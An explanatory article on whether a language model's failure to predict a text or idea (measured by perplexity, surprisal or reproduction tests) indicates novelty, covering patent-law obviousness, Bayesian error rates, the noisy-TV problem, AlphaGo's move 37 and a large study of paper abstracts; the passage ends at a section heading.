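# Using model predictability as a measure of novelty in research and evaluation

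## What does it mean for a model to predict a text or an idea?

Model predictability is a proposed measure of novelty. Researchers who use it test how well a language model can predict a piece of work, such as a scientific abstract, a theorem or a research proposal. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the model gives the work a low probability, or doesn't produce it when prompted, the work counts as new. Similarly, when a model predicts a test question too well, people who build tests for AI systems suspect that the question was in its training data.

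"Predict" has two meanings here. A researcher can give the model a finished text and measure the probability it assigns to each word, or withhold the text and check whether the model produces the same idea unaided. The two methods can give different results for the same work.

### Scoring a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a likely first token, and "Darwin" should be the most likely token after it.

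The same machinery can score a text that a person wrote. Instead of drawing tokens, the software feeds in the text's own tokens and records the probability that the model gave to each. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the text:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s(w_i)=-\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

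A token that the model predicts with certainty has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and gave it a passage on quantum physics that stops just before a temperature. The token "low" had a probability of 0.17, or 2.58 bits, and "room" had 0.05, or 4.42 bits. Observing quantum effects at room temperature is harder and less usual, so in this case the token with the higher surprisal is also the one a physicist would find more surprising.

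Likelihood shrinks with every token added, which makes any long text look less likely than a short one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(w_i)\right)=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

This form assumes natural logarithms; with surprisals in bits, one raises 2 to the average instead and gets the same number. Suppose that the words "The patient" come first and that a model gives the next four tokens these (invented) probabilities:

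| Token | Probability, given what precedes it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| recovered | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| after | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| two | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| weeks | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The likelihood is 1/256, so the surprisals add up to 8 bits and average 2, which gives a perplexity of 2² = 4. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, interpret perplexity as an average branching factor, which here means the model was as uncertain per token as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. If "transfusions" replaces "weeks" and has a probability of 1/512, the last surprisal rises from 1 bit to 9, the average from 2 to 4, and the perplexity from 4 to 16. The calculation does not take into account whether any doctor had tried this before.

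Some papers report log probabilities, and others report surprisal or perplexity. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these are transformations of a single quantity.

### A wording is not an idea

A twenty-token sentence with a perplexity of 10 has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰. In practice the model will never generate that exact sentence, even if its content is commonplace, because the same content can be worded in so many other ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same concept, but they compete for a fixed total of probability, so each word is less likely than the concept. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that a wrong answer can therefore score higher than the right one even when the right concept has more total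 probability, if most of that probability goes to synonyms of the right answer.

What a judge of ideas would like to know is therefore a sum,

$$P(\text{idea}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{s\in S}P(s\mid\text{prompt}),$$

where the prompt is the text given to the model and *S* is the set of all token sequences that express the idea. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines this quantity as the semantic probability. If ten million phrasings each have a probability of one in a billion, the sum is 1%, and the model will come out with the idea about once in a hundred tries without ever repeating a sentence.

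Nobody can compute the sum directly, because Wang's model has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, and no rule picks out the ones that express a given idea. So researchers sample answers and sort them by meaning. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) first restates the question in several ways and draws several answers to each version. The first answer starts a group, and every remaining answer whose numerical similarity to it passes a set threshold joins. The first answer left over starts the next group, and this repeats until none remain. Each group's share of the answers is its estimated probability. These estimates depend on the threshold, because a loose one merges two distinct ideas into one common idea and a strict one splits a common idea into several rare ones.

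Experiments can partly show how badly wording distorts an ordinary perplexity score. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, replaced more and more of the words in paper abstracts with synonyms, and the scores settled within half a standard deviation of the originals. This is only partly reassuring, because synonym swaps leave the sentence structure and the order of the argument unchanged, and in a normal distribution half a standard deviation would still move a middling paper past almost a fifth of the others. Style does affect scores. Of eight papers Wang examined that scored high although experts had found them less novel, two were full of formulas and another addressed the reader as "you".

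### The reproduction test

A reproduction test avoids the wording problem because it does not score the text. The tester gives a model the problem without the idea, proof or result in question, collects one or more answers, and has a person or another model check whether any of them matches. A match shows that the model can reach the idea from that prompt. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it cannot, since a rare answer may appear only if the model is asked more times.

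Whether a model has predicted an idea depends on what counts as a match. Take a proposal to detect lying in a language model by training a classifier on its internal activations just before it answers. Almost any capable model will pass if "look at the activations" counts as a match, but few answers may qualify if they must include the timing. Testers who don't set the required level of detail in advance can get either result from the same transcripts.

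### What the result depends on

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested each on the same set of text from that newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, because each is based on an average over a different number of tokens.

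The prompt matters just as much, because each probability depends on the preceding text. "Darwin" is a rare word in English, but it is almost certain to follow "Charles" in an answer about *The Origin of Species*. Similarly, a research idea that is unlikely given only a request for ideas can become very likely if the prompt describes the problem in the terms its solution uses.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. A model that has trained on a text gives it an artificially high probability, so a novelty score for a paper means little unless the paper is later than the cutoff. Developers publish cutoff dates, but these are rough guides. OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, while the tests in *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the end of its reliable knowledge at September 2023, and the model's own answer, when prompted, is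 September 2021. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that the factual accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B drops to chance ten quarters before its official cutoff. A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which treats only the release date as a strict upper limit, barring later additions to the standing instructions that the provider places before a user's text.

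These errors call for different precautions. To be confident that a model was not trained on a paper, a tester should pick one that appeared after the model's release. To claim that an idea is new because it is missing from a model's answers, the tester needs the earlier, measured date, because an idea published between that date and the official cutoff may be missing from the answers even though it is well known in the field.

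### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a network trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards it for answers that people prefer. A base model's probabilities estimate how text in its training data continues, but after post-training its probabilities no longer track how common a text is.

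Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared RLHF models with their base models on web pages, Wikipedia, research papers, news and assistant dialogues. The RLHF models were worse at predicting every kind of text, including the dialogues, and further training on the target texts did not close the gap. On text they had generated themselves, the RLHF models gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7.

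Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how this affects repeated sampling. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o two hundred times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of the calls. In three model families, the post-trained version strayed further from a requested distribution than its base version did, and in the one family whose training stages they could examine separately, the error grew at every stage. The base models also failed on the harder targets. A model giving an idea in 60 of 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence that the idea is common. A chat model may also keep repeating its most likely answer and never give the second most likely, so an idea can fail a reproduction test even though the model can produce it.

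Post-training also skews comparisons between human and machine writing. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, took published short stories and compared each author's next sentence with one that a model wrote in its place. Across 28 models, the human sentences typically had two to four times the surprisal of the model's sentences. Some gap is inevitable, because a model draws its sentences from the same distribution used to score them, but the gap was wider in post-trained models than in base ones.

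*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compares surprisal with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning weakened the agreement between the two, except in Llama models on one kind of dataset. This is a good reason to use a base model when measuring novelty from token probabilities. Reproduction tests, however, need a model that follows instructions.

### New to whom?

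Novelty is relative to a body of knowledge. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the standard distinction in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004). She calls a surprising and valuable idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is psychologically creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first, unless an adult had introduced the key ideas into the conversation. Similarly, a test of whether a model can reproduce an idea is invalid if the prompt hints at that idea.

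Researchers usually care whether an idea is new to the literature, meaning absent from work published up to some date. This standard falls between Boden's two. If a chemist writes an idea in a notebook and never publishes it, the idea is new to the literature when someone else prints it, though not new in history. "New to the model" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the training data did not contain the idea, or that the model does not produce it when asked. Like the girl, a model can work out an idea it has never been exposed to. It can also train on a paper and never produce the ideas in it.

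Boden defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and an idea can have some of these qualities without the others. She also separates kinds of surprise. An outsider winning the Derby is merely unlikely, whereas other ideas surprise because they turn out to fit a familiar way of thinking, or because they had seemed impossible. Surprisal measures the first kind, unlikelihood. Predictability is also separate from difficulty. Mathematicians could recite Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries before Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the statement was highly predictable, while the proof was both new and extremely hard. Nor does novelty guarantee value. Boden remarks that a computer could produce novel combinations of ideas indefinitely, but that most would be of no interest without some intelligible link between the parts.

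| Example | Wording | Would a model offer the idea if asked? | In the literature? | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty random letters | Improbable | No | No | No |
| A standard health survey in a country where nobody has run it | Predictable | Yes | No | Probably |
| A textbook fact retold in rhyming slang | Improbable | Yes | Yes | Adds nothing |
| A sound result in a thesis that exists only on paper | Ordinary | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
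| A fluent plan to forecast earthquakes from the price of tea | Ordinary | Unlikely | Probably not | No |
| The first proof of a famous conjecture | Statement predictable, proof not | Statement yes, proof no | Statement only | Yes |

A predictability filter keeps or discards work according to its likelihood under a model or the outcome of a reproduction test. A filter that kept only what the model fails to produce would keep the random letters and the tea-price forecast and discard the health survey.

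## Why might unpredictability be evidence of novelty?

Some mathematicians state in their papers that they obtained the results with AI. In *Using ai to certify novelty*, the theoretical computer scientist Emanuele Viola (2026) suggests that authors could state the opposite, that AI could not prove their results, and share the conversation in which a model tried and failed. Viola thinks this could help referees by serving as proof of "non-triviality or novelty".

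The political scientist Erik Gahner Larsen, in *Novel ideas and LLMs*, uses a similar test to rule ideas out. If a simple prompt gets the basic point of an idea out of a language model, Gahner Larsen does not count the idea as novel. The example is a post of Gahner Larsen's own, which listed ten reasons why opinion polls can differ from election results. ChatGPT gave a roughly similar list on request, so by this rule the post was not novel. (The post dated from the year before, so ChatGPT may even have trained on it.)

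Viola treats a model's failure as a sign that work is new, whereas Gahner Larsen treats its success as a sign that work is old. Either rule could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Banality as a short program

Viola had already tried to use Kolmogorov complexity to define banality in mathematics, novels, films and music. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) also applies this measure to creative works. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because one line of code can print them, whereas a million random letters almost certainly require a program about as long as the letters themselves.

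Viola's definition needs the conditional version, in which the program can consult other material free of charge:

$$K(x\mid y)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p,y)=x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a fixed computer, *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits and *y* is the material it can read. An object *x* is banal if this number is low when *y* is everything else that exists. A song that changes six words of an older song is banal, because a short program can copy the old one and make six substitutions.

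No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Viola accepts that the definition is impractical and proposes language models as a rough substitute, much as some researchers already use file compressors such as ZIP. This makes sense because a language model can also work as a compressor. If the surprisals of a text add up to 8 bits, anyone with the same model can store the text in about 8 bits.

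For proofs, model predictability is arguably a better measure than Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program runs. A short program can list all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that establishes a given statement. Every provable theorem therefore has a proof with low complexity given the statement, however deep the theorem is. But most of the difficulty of mathematics lies in searching for the proof, and a model with an hour to find one faces that difficulty.

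A highly complex result isn't necessarily interesting either. In *Quantifying novelty in mathematics*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Rodriguez Caballero guessed that novelty appears when a chain of deductions reaches an expression more complex than any before it. But adding two random thousand-digit numbers would probably produce such an expression, and the sum would not be interesting.

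### The same test in patent law

Patent lawyers have discussed a reproduction test for years, and they separate two questions that Viola's phrase combines. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, explains that an invention is "anticipated" if someone has already made it, and "obvious" if nobody has but the step was within the expected skill of people in the field. To judge obviousness, examiners imagine a person of ordinary skill who knows the existing work.

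Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), argues that once a field routinely uses machines that can invent, such a machine should replace the imaginary skilled person by whom patent law judges whether an invention is obvious. A patent examiner could then ask whether standard machines can reproduce the invention easily enough. As the machines improve, fewer inventions will pass this test, and eventually perhaps none will, which would end patents in their present form.

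Abbott specifies details that Viola and Gahner Larsen leave open. A machine that produces semi-random output might recreate any invention given 7.5 million years, so the test needs a time limit. For a new catalyst for refining petroleum, Abbott suggests giving IBM's Watson all the public data and one day. If a field uses two machines, the patent office could refuse a patent when the invention is obvious to either machine, or only when it is obvious to both. Abbott prefers the second rule because it rewards a machine that outperforms its competitors.

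The US Patent and Trademark Office has not adopted the idea, though Abbott sent it the article in November 2019. In its 2024 guidance on obviousness, the office said it was not addressing the effect of AI. Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that officials confirmed the office's own AI tools apply the conventional standard. The question is still open, since Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) lists skilled people equipped with AI among the issues the office is monitoring.

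Some of the criticism applies to reproduction tests in general. *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a post on the patent law blog Written Description, objects that the outcome depends on how someone states the problem to the machine. For many inventions, finding the problem was the hard part, and a tester who states it has already done that part for the machine. Predictable ideas can also be worth pursuing. The post points out that many promising drug candidates are already obvious, yet companies still need patents to recover the cost of clinical trials.

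Abbott's test does not measure novelty, which examiners check separately by comparing the invention with earlier work. Viola's certificate is also more convincing as evidence of non-triviality than of novelty. Most theorems in new papers are new in the narrow sense that nobody has published them before. A referee also wants to know whether a competent reader could have proved the result in an afternoon, and a strong model's failure after a serious attempt is good evidence that they could not.

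### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating failure as a sign of novelty can be set out as a deduction:

1. The model has absorbed what is known.
2. The model can predict what it has absorbed.
3. Therefore, what the model cannot predict is not known.

The conclusion follows, but neither premise is true without exceptions.

A model may fail to produce a result that is already in print. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper that solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the paper's author had not realised. If a model had not learned that remark in training and had then failed to solve the problem, Viola's certificate would have labelled a decades-old solution as new. Private knowledge causes similar errors. Abbott imagines a health insurer that uses Watson to find new uses for existing drugs in the records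 of its millions of members. Another machine might be unable to repeat the analysis only because it lacks those records.

GPT-4o tends to answer 42 when asked for a random number, which is a counterexample to the second premise. The model has certainly learned the number 17, but a tester might have to sample many answers before it appears. A model can likewise have learned a proof technique and not apply it to the problem in the prompt.

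Gahner Larsen's rule that predictable ideas are old does not follow from these two premises alone. It also requires that the model can predict *only* what it has absorbed. Gahner Larsen takes this as an axiom and describes language models as summaries of a large amount of text. Perritt assumes something similar in arguing that AI can replicate methodical experimentation like Thomas Edison's but not sudden insights like Nikola Tesla's. Inventions that come from such insights would therefore stay patentable.

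Simple arithmetic refutes the axiom. If a model correctly adds two random twenty-digit numbers, the sum is almost certainly in no document it was trained on. A less trivial case appears in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), where the mathematician Isaac Rajagopal describes an idea in one of the model's proofs as, as far as he can tell, "completely original". Gahner Larsen could reply that whatever a model produces is by definition not novel, though Gahner Larsen acknowledges that readers may see a "no true Scotsman" fallacy here. But a rule that is true by definition can't be used to find out whether anyone had the idea before.

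Gahner Larsen also argues empirically that the more novel an idea is, the more people disagree about its value, whereas developers train models towards answers that raters agree on. This is a good reason to expect that models seldom volunteer new ideas, but it does not show that they can't produce them.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

The premises are more plausible if weakened to "the model has absorbed most of what is known" and "it can predict most of what it has absorbed." But then the conclusion no longer follows. Most of the work the model fails to predict may still be known, because there is far more known work than new work.

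Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change one's mind. Let *N* mean that a piece of work is new and *F* that the model fails to reproduce it:

$$\frac{P(N\mid F)}{P(\text{not }N\mid F)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)}\times\frac{P(F\mid N)}{P(F\mid \text{not }N)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the model fails on new work with how often it fails on known work. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a failure is no evidence of novelty.

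Suppose that an editor receives 1,000 research ideas, of which only 50 are new. The model fails to reproduce 90% of the new ideas and 20% of the known ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Model fails | Model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Already known | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 4.5 to 19. Of the 235 ideas the model fails to predict, 45 are new, or 19%. That is almost four times the starting rate of 5%, but an editor who accepted all 235 as new would be wrong about four out of five.

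The result depends on two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of known ideas that the model fails to reproduce (20% here), and the miss rate is the share of new ideas that it does reproduce (10%). When new work is rare, the false alarm rate matters far more. Among the ideas the model fails to reproduce, 19% are new. Cutting the miss rate to zero would raise that share only to 21%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 70%.

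Asking the model more than once can reduce false alarms. If three attempts were independent and an idea passed only when all three failed, the false alarm rate would drop from 20% to 0.8%, and 83% of the ideas that passed would be new, but the test would also miss 27% of the new ideas. The actual gain would be smaller, because a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. Using different models should help more. A tester who wants few false alarms should also fail an idea if any one machine succeeds, a rule that Abbott rejects.

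Another weakness of Viola's certificate is that the author who runs the test wants the model to fail. A vague prompt, a weak model or a single short attempt makes failure more likely, whether the result is known or new. Sharing the conversation helps because a referee can see how hard the author tried and repeat the test with a better prompt.

Gahner Larsen's rule appears to do better in the table. Of the 765 ideas that the model reproduces, 760 are known, which is over 99%. But calling every idea old without running any test would already be right 95% of the time. The rule also rejects five of the 50 new ideas, and it will reject more as models get better at working out things that nobody has written down.

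### The noisy TV problem

Any filter that keeps what a model cannot predict would keep a string of forty random letters. Researchers who build curious software agents ran into the same problem long ago.

A curiosity-driven agent learns by acting in an environment and receives a reward when its predictions about what it will see next are wrong. The reward is meant to make it seek out places it doesn't yet understand. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this method in 1991, and its trouble with random environments emerged quickly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict every pixel, so it stays curious about the leaves forever, although they have no bearing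 on anything it does.

The usual example of something that stays unpredictable however long it is watched is a television that changes channels at random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a TV in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The study explains that even an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings will seek out the most random events, because its expected reward is their entropy, or average surprisal. Such an agent gets a reward of one bit for each toss of a fair coin, no matter how many tosses it has already seen.

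*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured how rewarding prediction error can harm learning, using a grid of 900 cells that each showed a pattern of 200 pixels. An agent could learn the pattern in 450 of the cells, while the noisy cells showed new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent that moved at random had an average prediction error of 2.348 on the learnable cells. An agent rewarded for prediction error had an error of 7.114 on those cells, about the same as the 7.07 that the best possible predictor would have on pure noise.

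Written work contains noise of this kind too. Each random decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits of surprisal, so a table with 500 unpredictable digits of laboratory readings adds about 1,660 bits to a paper's total, even if the experiment was routine. Misprints and sample numbers also add to it. The noise doesn't have to be truly random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* warns that a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem. For example, a Finnish weather report has high surprisal for a model that has seen little Finnish.

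One long-standing response, also from Schmidhuber, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for getting them wrong. But *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem.

### Gwern Branwen's objections

In a thread about benchmarking creativity on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern Branwen raised two objections to likelihood-based measures. The first, a practical one, was that a useful benchmark has to run on the models most people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers do not expose the probabilities it would need. Even where a company does provide probabilities, post-training has distorted them.

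A reply in the thread pointed out that OpenAI's interface does return log probabilities. These covered only the tokens the model itself had written, so a tester could not use them to score someone else's text. Another commenter suggested that a law could force companies to run such tests, and Branwen answered, "I won't hold my breath." The lack of log probabilities for outside texts does not affect Viola's and Gahner Larsen's tests, which need only the model's written answers.

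Branwen also objected that passages with high perplexity rarely look interesting. Branwen had looked at text with each word highlighted by likelihood, and the improbable parts didn't much resemble what a reader would find surprising. Compression scores for program code also gave odd results, such as JavaScript being the best programming language.

The commenter who had proposed a compression measure defended part of the idea, arguing that the failures of simple compressors such as gzip are weak evidence of what a language model could do, because those compressors mostly detect repeated words and can hardly learn. But the commenter had also run some tests, training a model briefly on a document and measuring how far its perplexity fell. By that measure, an OpenAI announcement about its board was more novel than the Wikipedia article on LK-99, a material that researchers had claimed was a room-temperature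 superconductor. The commenter had expected the reverse, since the announcement was deliberately vague, and agreed that perplexity was not a great place to start.

### Move 37

The best-known example of improbability as evidence of novelty comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of about 13 bits.

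That figure came from a network trained to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo combined it with a second network, which estimated from a position who would win, and with a search through possible continuations. At each step the search explored the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *P* is the probability from the human-trained network, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and *Q* is the average estimated outcome of those tries. A low *P* makes the bonus *u* small, so its improbability counted against move 37. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reasons that *Q* must have been very high to make up for this, and that AlphaGo must have discovered the move's value in the games it played against itself.

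When AlphaGo played move 37, the board had more than 300 empty points, and most of them would have been terrible places to play. The human-trained network would have given many of those a tiny probability too, so a player who simply chose an unlikely move would almost certainly have chosen a bad one. Move 37 was different because it improved AlphaGo's chances of winning. Later analysis supports that judgement. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the Go program KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

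Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had odds of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him to his only win. People remember these two moves because they worked, but not the equally improbable ones that lost. AlphaGo could test its unusual moves over millions of games, each with a clear winner. A referee can check an improbable theorem by reading its proof, but an improbable research proposal can't be tested until someone does the research.

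## Do papers that surprise a model turn out to be novel?

In the largest test so far, published in September 2025, Zhang and Evans computed the perplexity of more than two million paper abstracts using five openly available models: GPT-2, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. To avoid papers in the training data, they tested each model only on papers from after its knowledge cutoff, which they put at the end of 2017 for GPT-2 and spring 2023 for the other four. They compared the scores with how experts, reviewers, journals and funders had treated the papers.

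The study tests whether perplexity correlates with outcomes that might accompany novelty, such as disagreement among reviewers. Nobody checked whether the ideas in high-scoring papers were missing from earlier literature.

The cutoffs also may not keep all the scored papers out of a model's training data. Of the 1,784,215 papers in the natural and social sciences that Zhang and Evans scored with Llama-3-8B, 1,567,755 came out between April and December 2023, before Meta released the model in April 2024. Many papers also circulate online as preprints for months before a journal publishes them, so a model may have trained on a paper that officially appeared after the model's cutoff. Such leaks would lower scores more in physics and computer science, where preprints are more common, than in clinical medicine.

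### One improbable word

Zhang and Evans illustrate the method with an abstract about how liquids turn into glass. After describing a problem, the abstract continues: "As the solution, the distortions-sensitive and linearized derivative-based analysis is proposed." Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ (about one in half a million), a surprisal of 19 bits. The whole phrase "distortions-sensitive" ranked in the top 0.18% for perplexity among tokens in the same journal's abstracts.

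Zhang and Evans attribute the low probability to an unexpected method, but part of it may come from the wording. Many words could follow "As the solution, the", so almost any specific term would have been improbable there. The term also starts with a plural noun, while English compounds of this type usually start with a singular one, and Zhang and Evans themselves drop the "s" when they describe the "distortion-sensitive analysis". A low probability also doesn't distinguish a newly coined term from one that a few specialists have used for years.

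A single improbable token has a limited effect on an abstract's perplexity. In a 200-token abstract with a perplexity of 9.15, the average for research articles under Llama-3-8B, replacing one token of average surprisal with "distort" would raise the perplexity to about 9.7. A high score therefore requires many improbable tokens, which can come from the abstract's ideas, vocabulary or grammar.

### What different kinds of paper scored

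Zhang and Evans asked 11 scientists from several fields to name papers they found surprising or unsurprising, and received 33 surprising and 20 unsurprising ones. They also collected 33 papers from three lists of highlights for 2024: Nature's 10, which profiles people who helped shape science that year, *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs, and the "fascinating findings" of *Chemical & Engineering News*. These are the averages under Llama-3-8B:

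| Group | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Papers the panel called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers linked to Nature's 10 | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* findings | 12.19 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs | 11.02 |
| Papers the panel called unsurprising | 9.14 or 9.63 |
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| Review articles | 8.97 |

Zhang and Evans report two values for the unsurprising papers, 9.14 in a figure caption and 9.63 in the methods section. Only 9.63 is consistent with their test result.

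The panel's two groups differ clearly on average, but they overlap. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen surprising paper would outscore a randomly chosen unsurprising one about 74% of the time. This measure, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The panel had picked clear cases, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary papers, but the average score of its unsurprising papers was still higher than the scores of 64% of all the papers in the sample.

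Review articles are a harder test. They mainly summarise existing work, so a good measure of novelty should score them well below research articles. Under Llama-3-8B, the gap was only 0.18, or 3% of a standard deviation. OLMo-1B separated them better, with reviews at 12.27 and research articles at 13.62. Under DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reviews scored higher than research articles, although the averages reported for that model are inconsistent with its overall mean.

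The scores of celebrated papers would be hard to use as a filter. The Nature's 10 papers averaged 12.25, but 17.8% of the science papers scored at least that high, so a threshold of 12.25 would select about 318,000 papers.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings prove unreliable, through error or fraud. The 327 retracted research articles averaged 12.09, almost the same as the papers linked to Nature's 10 and higher than the *Physics World* breakthroughs.

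One explanation is that false results are often surprising. A model trained on the scientific literature has learned much about what usually happens in experiments, and a fabricated or mistaken result may depart from that pattern just as a real discovery does. Scientists have the same problem, since a claim that contradicts well-established findings is more likely than most to be wrong.

Odd wording could also be responsible. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, sometimes copy text and swap in synonyms to evade plagiarism software. This produces phrases like "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", to which a language model would assign a very low probability. The sample may contain many such papers, because it covers only work published after March 2023 and already retracted by the time of the study, and blatant fakes are usually discovered sooner than subtle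 errors. Zhang and Evans do not separate these explanations.

A fabricated result can still be new if nobody has reported it before, so the retracted papers don't count against perplexity as a measure of novelty. They are, however, a strong objection to using it as a measure of value. Zhang and Evans accept that surprise alone does not predict success.

### Journals and reviewers

In the natural and social sciences, Zhang and Evans found that papers with high perplexity appeared unusually often in both the top 5% and the bottom 5% of journals by impact factor (the average number of citations in a year to the papers a journal published in the previous two years). They suggest that surprising work either convinces an elite journal to take a risk or ends up in an obscure one.

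Most of the link between high perplexity and the least prestigious journals came from differences in the papers' fields, abstract lengths and publication dates. With perplexity measured by Llama-3-8B, each 2.7-fold increase multiplied a paper's odds of being in a top journal by 1.72 and its odds of being in a bottom journal by 1.85. After controlling for those three differences, the figures were 1.84 and 1.17.

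Both effects are small for realistic differences in score. Suppose a paper's score rose from 9.63, the unsurprising group's average, to 13.20, the surprising group's average. With the controls in place, its chance of being in a top journal would rise from 5% to about 6%, and its chance of being in a bottom journal would rise from 5% to about 5.2%. The link with top journals was far stronger than average in agricultural science but slightly negative in engineering and mathematics.

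In the arts and humanities, the pattern reversed. The same increase in perplexity multiplied the odds of appearing in a top journal by 0.28 and in a bottom journal by 3.91. Zhang and Evans conclude that the sciences reward surprise and the humanities do not. But adding the controls changed these figures to 0.75 and 1.58, so differences between kinds of paper also accounted for much of the reversal. Clumsy English abstracts in small national journals could produce a similar pattern, regardless of the papers' ideas.

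The results for peer review are mixed. Zhang and Evans measured the gap between the highest and lowest rating that each of 8,005 conference papers received. Under OLMo-7B, the gap averaged 2.23 points for the most perplexing fifth of papers and 2.10 for the least perplexing fifth. Under Llama-3-8B, the averages were 2.17 and 2.13, a difference that chance could easily explain. Under both models, reviewers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often about the more perplexing papers.

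Zhang and Evans looked at how long journals took to accept another 297,101 papers. A 2.7-fold increase in perplexity multiplied a paper's odds of being among the slowest 1% of acceptances by 1.23 and its odds of being among the fastest 1% by 1.92. They report that perplexing papers wait longer, but perplexity was more strongly linked to very fast acceptance than to very slow acceptance.

The papers' references are better evidence that perplexity is linked to ideas. Science papers with high perplexity cited more work from outside their own fields, as well as older and less popular work. The choice of references does not depend on the abstract's style, but a paper that draws on two fields will also mix their vocabularies, which makes its text harder to predict.

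### Why a tiny correlation can be highly significant

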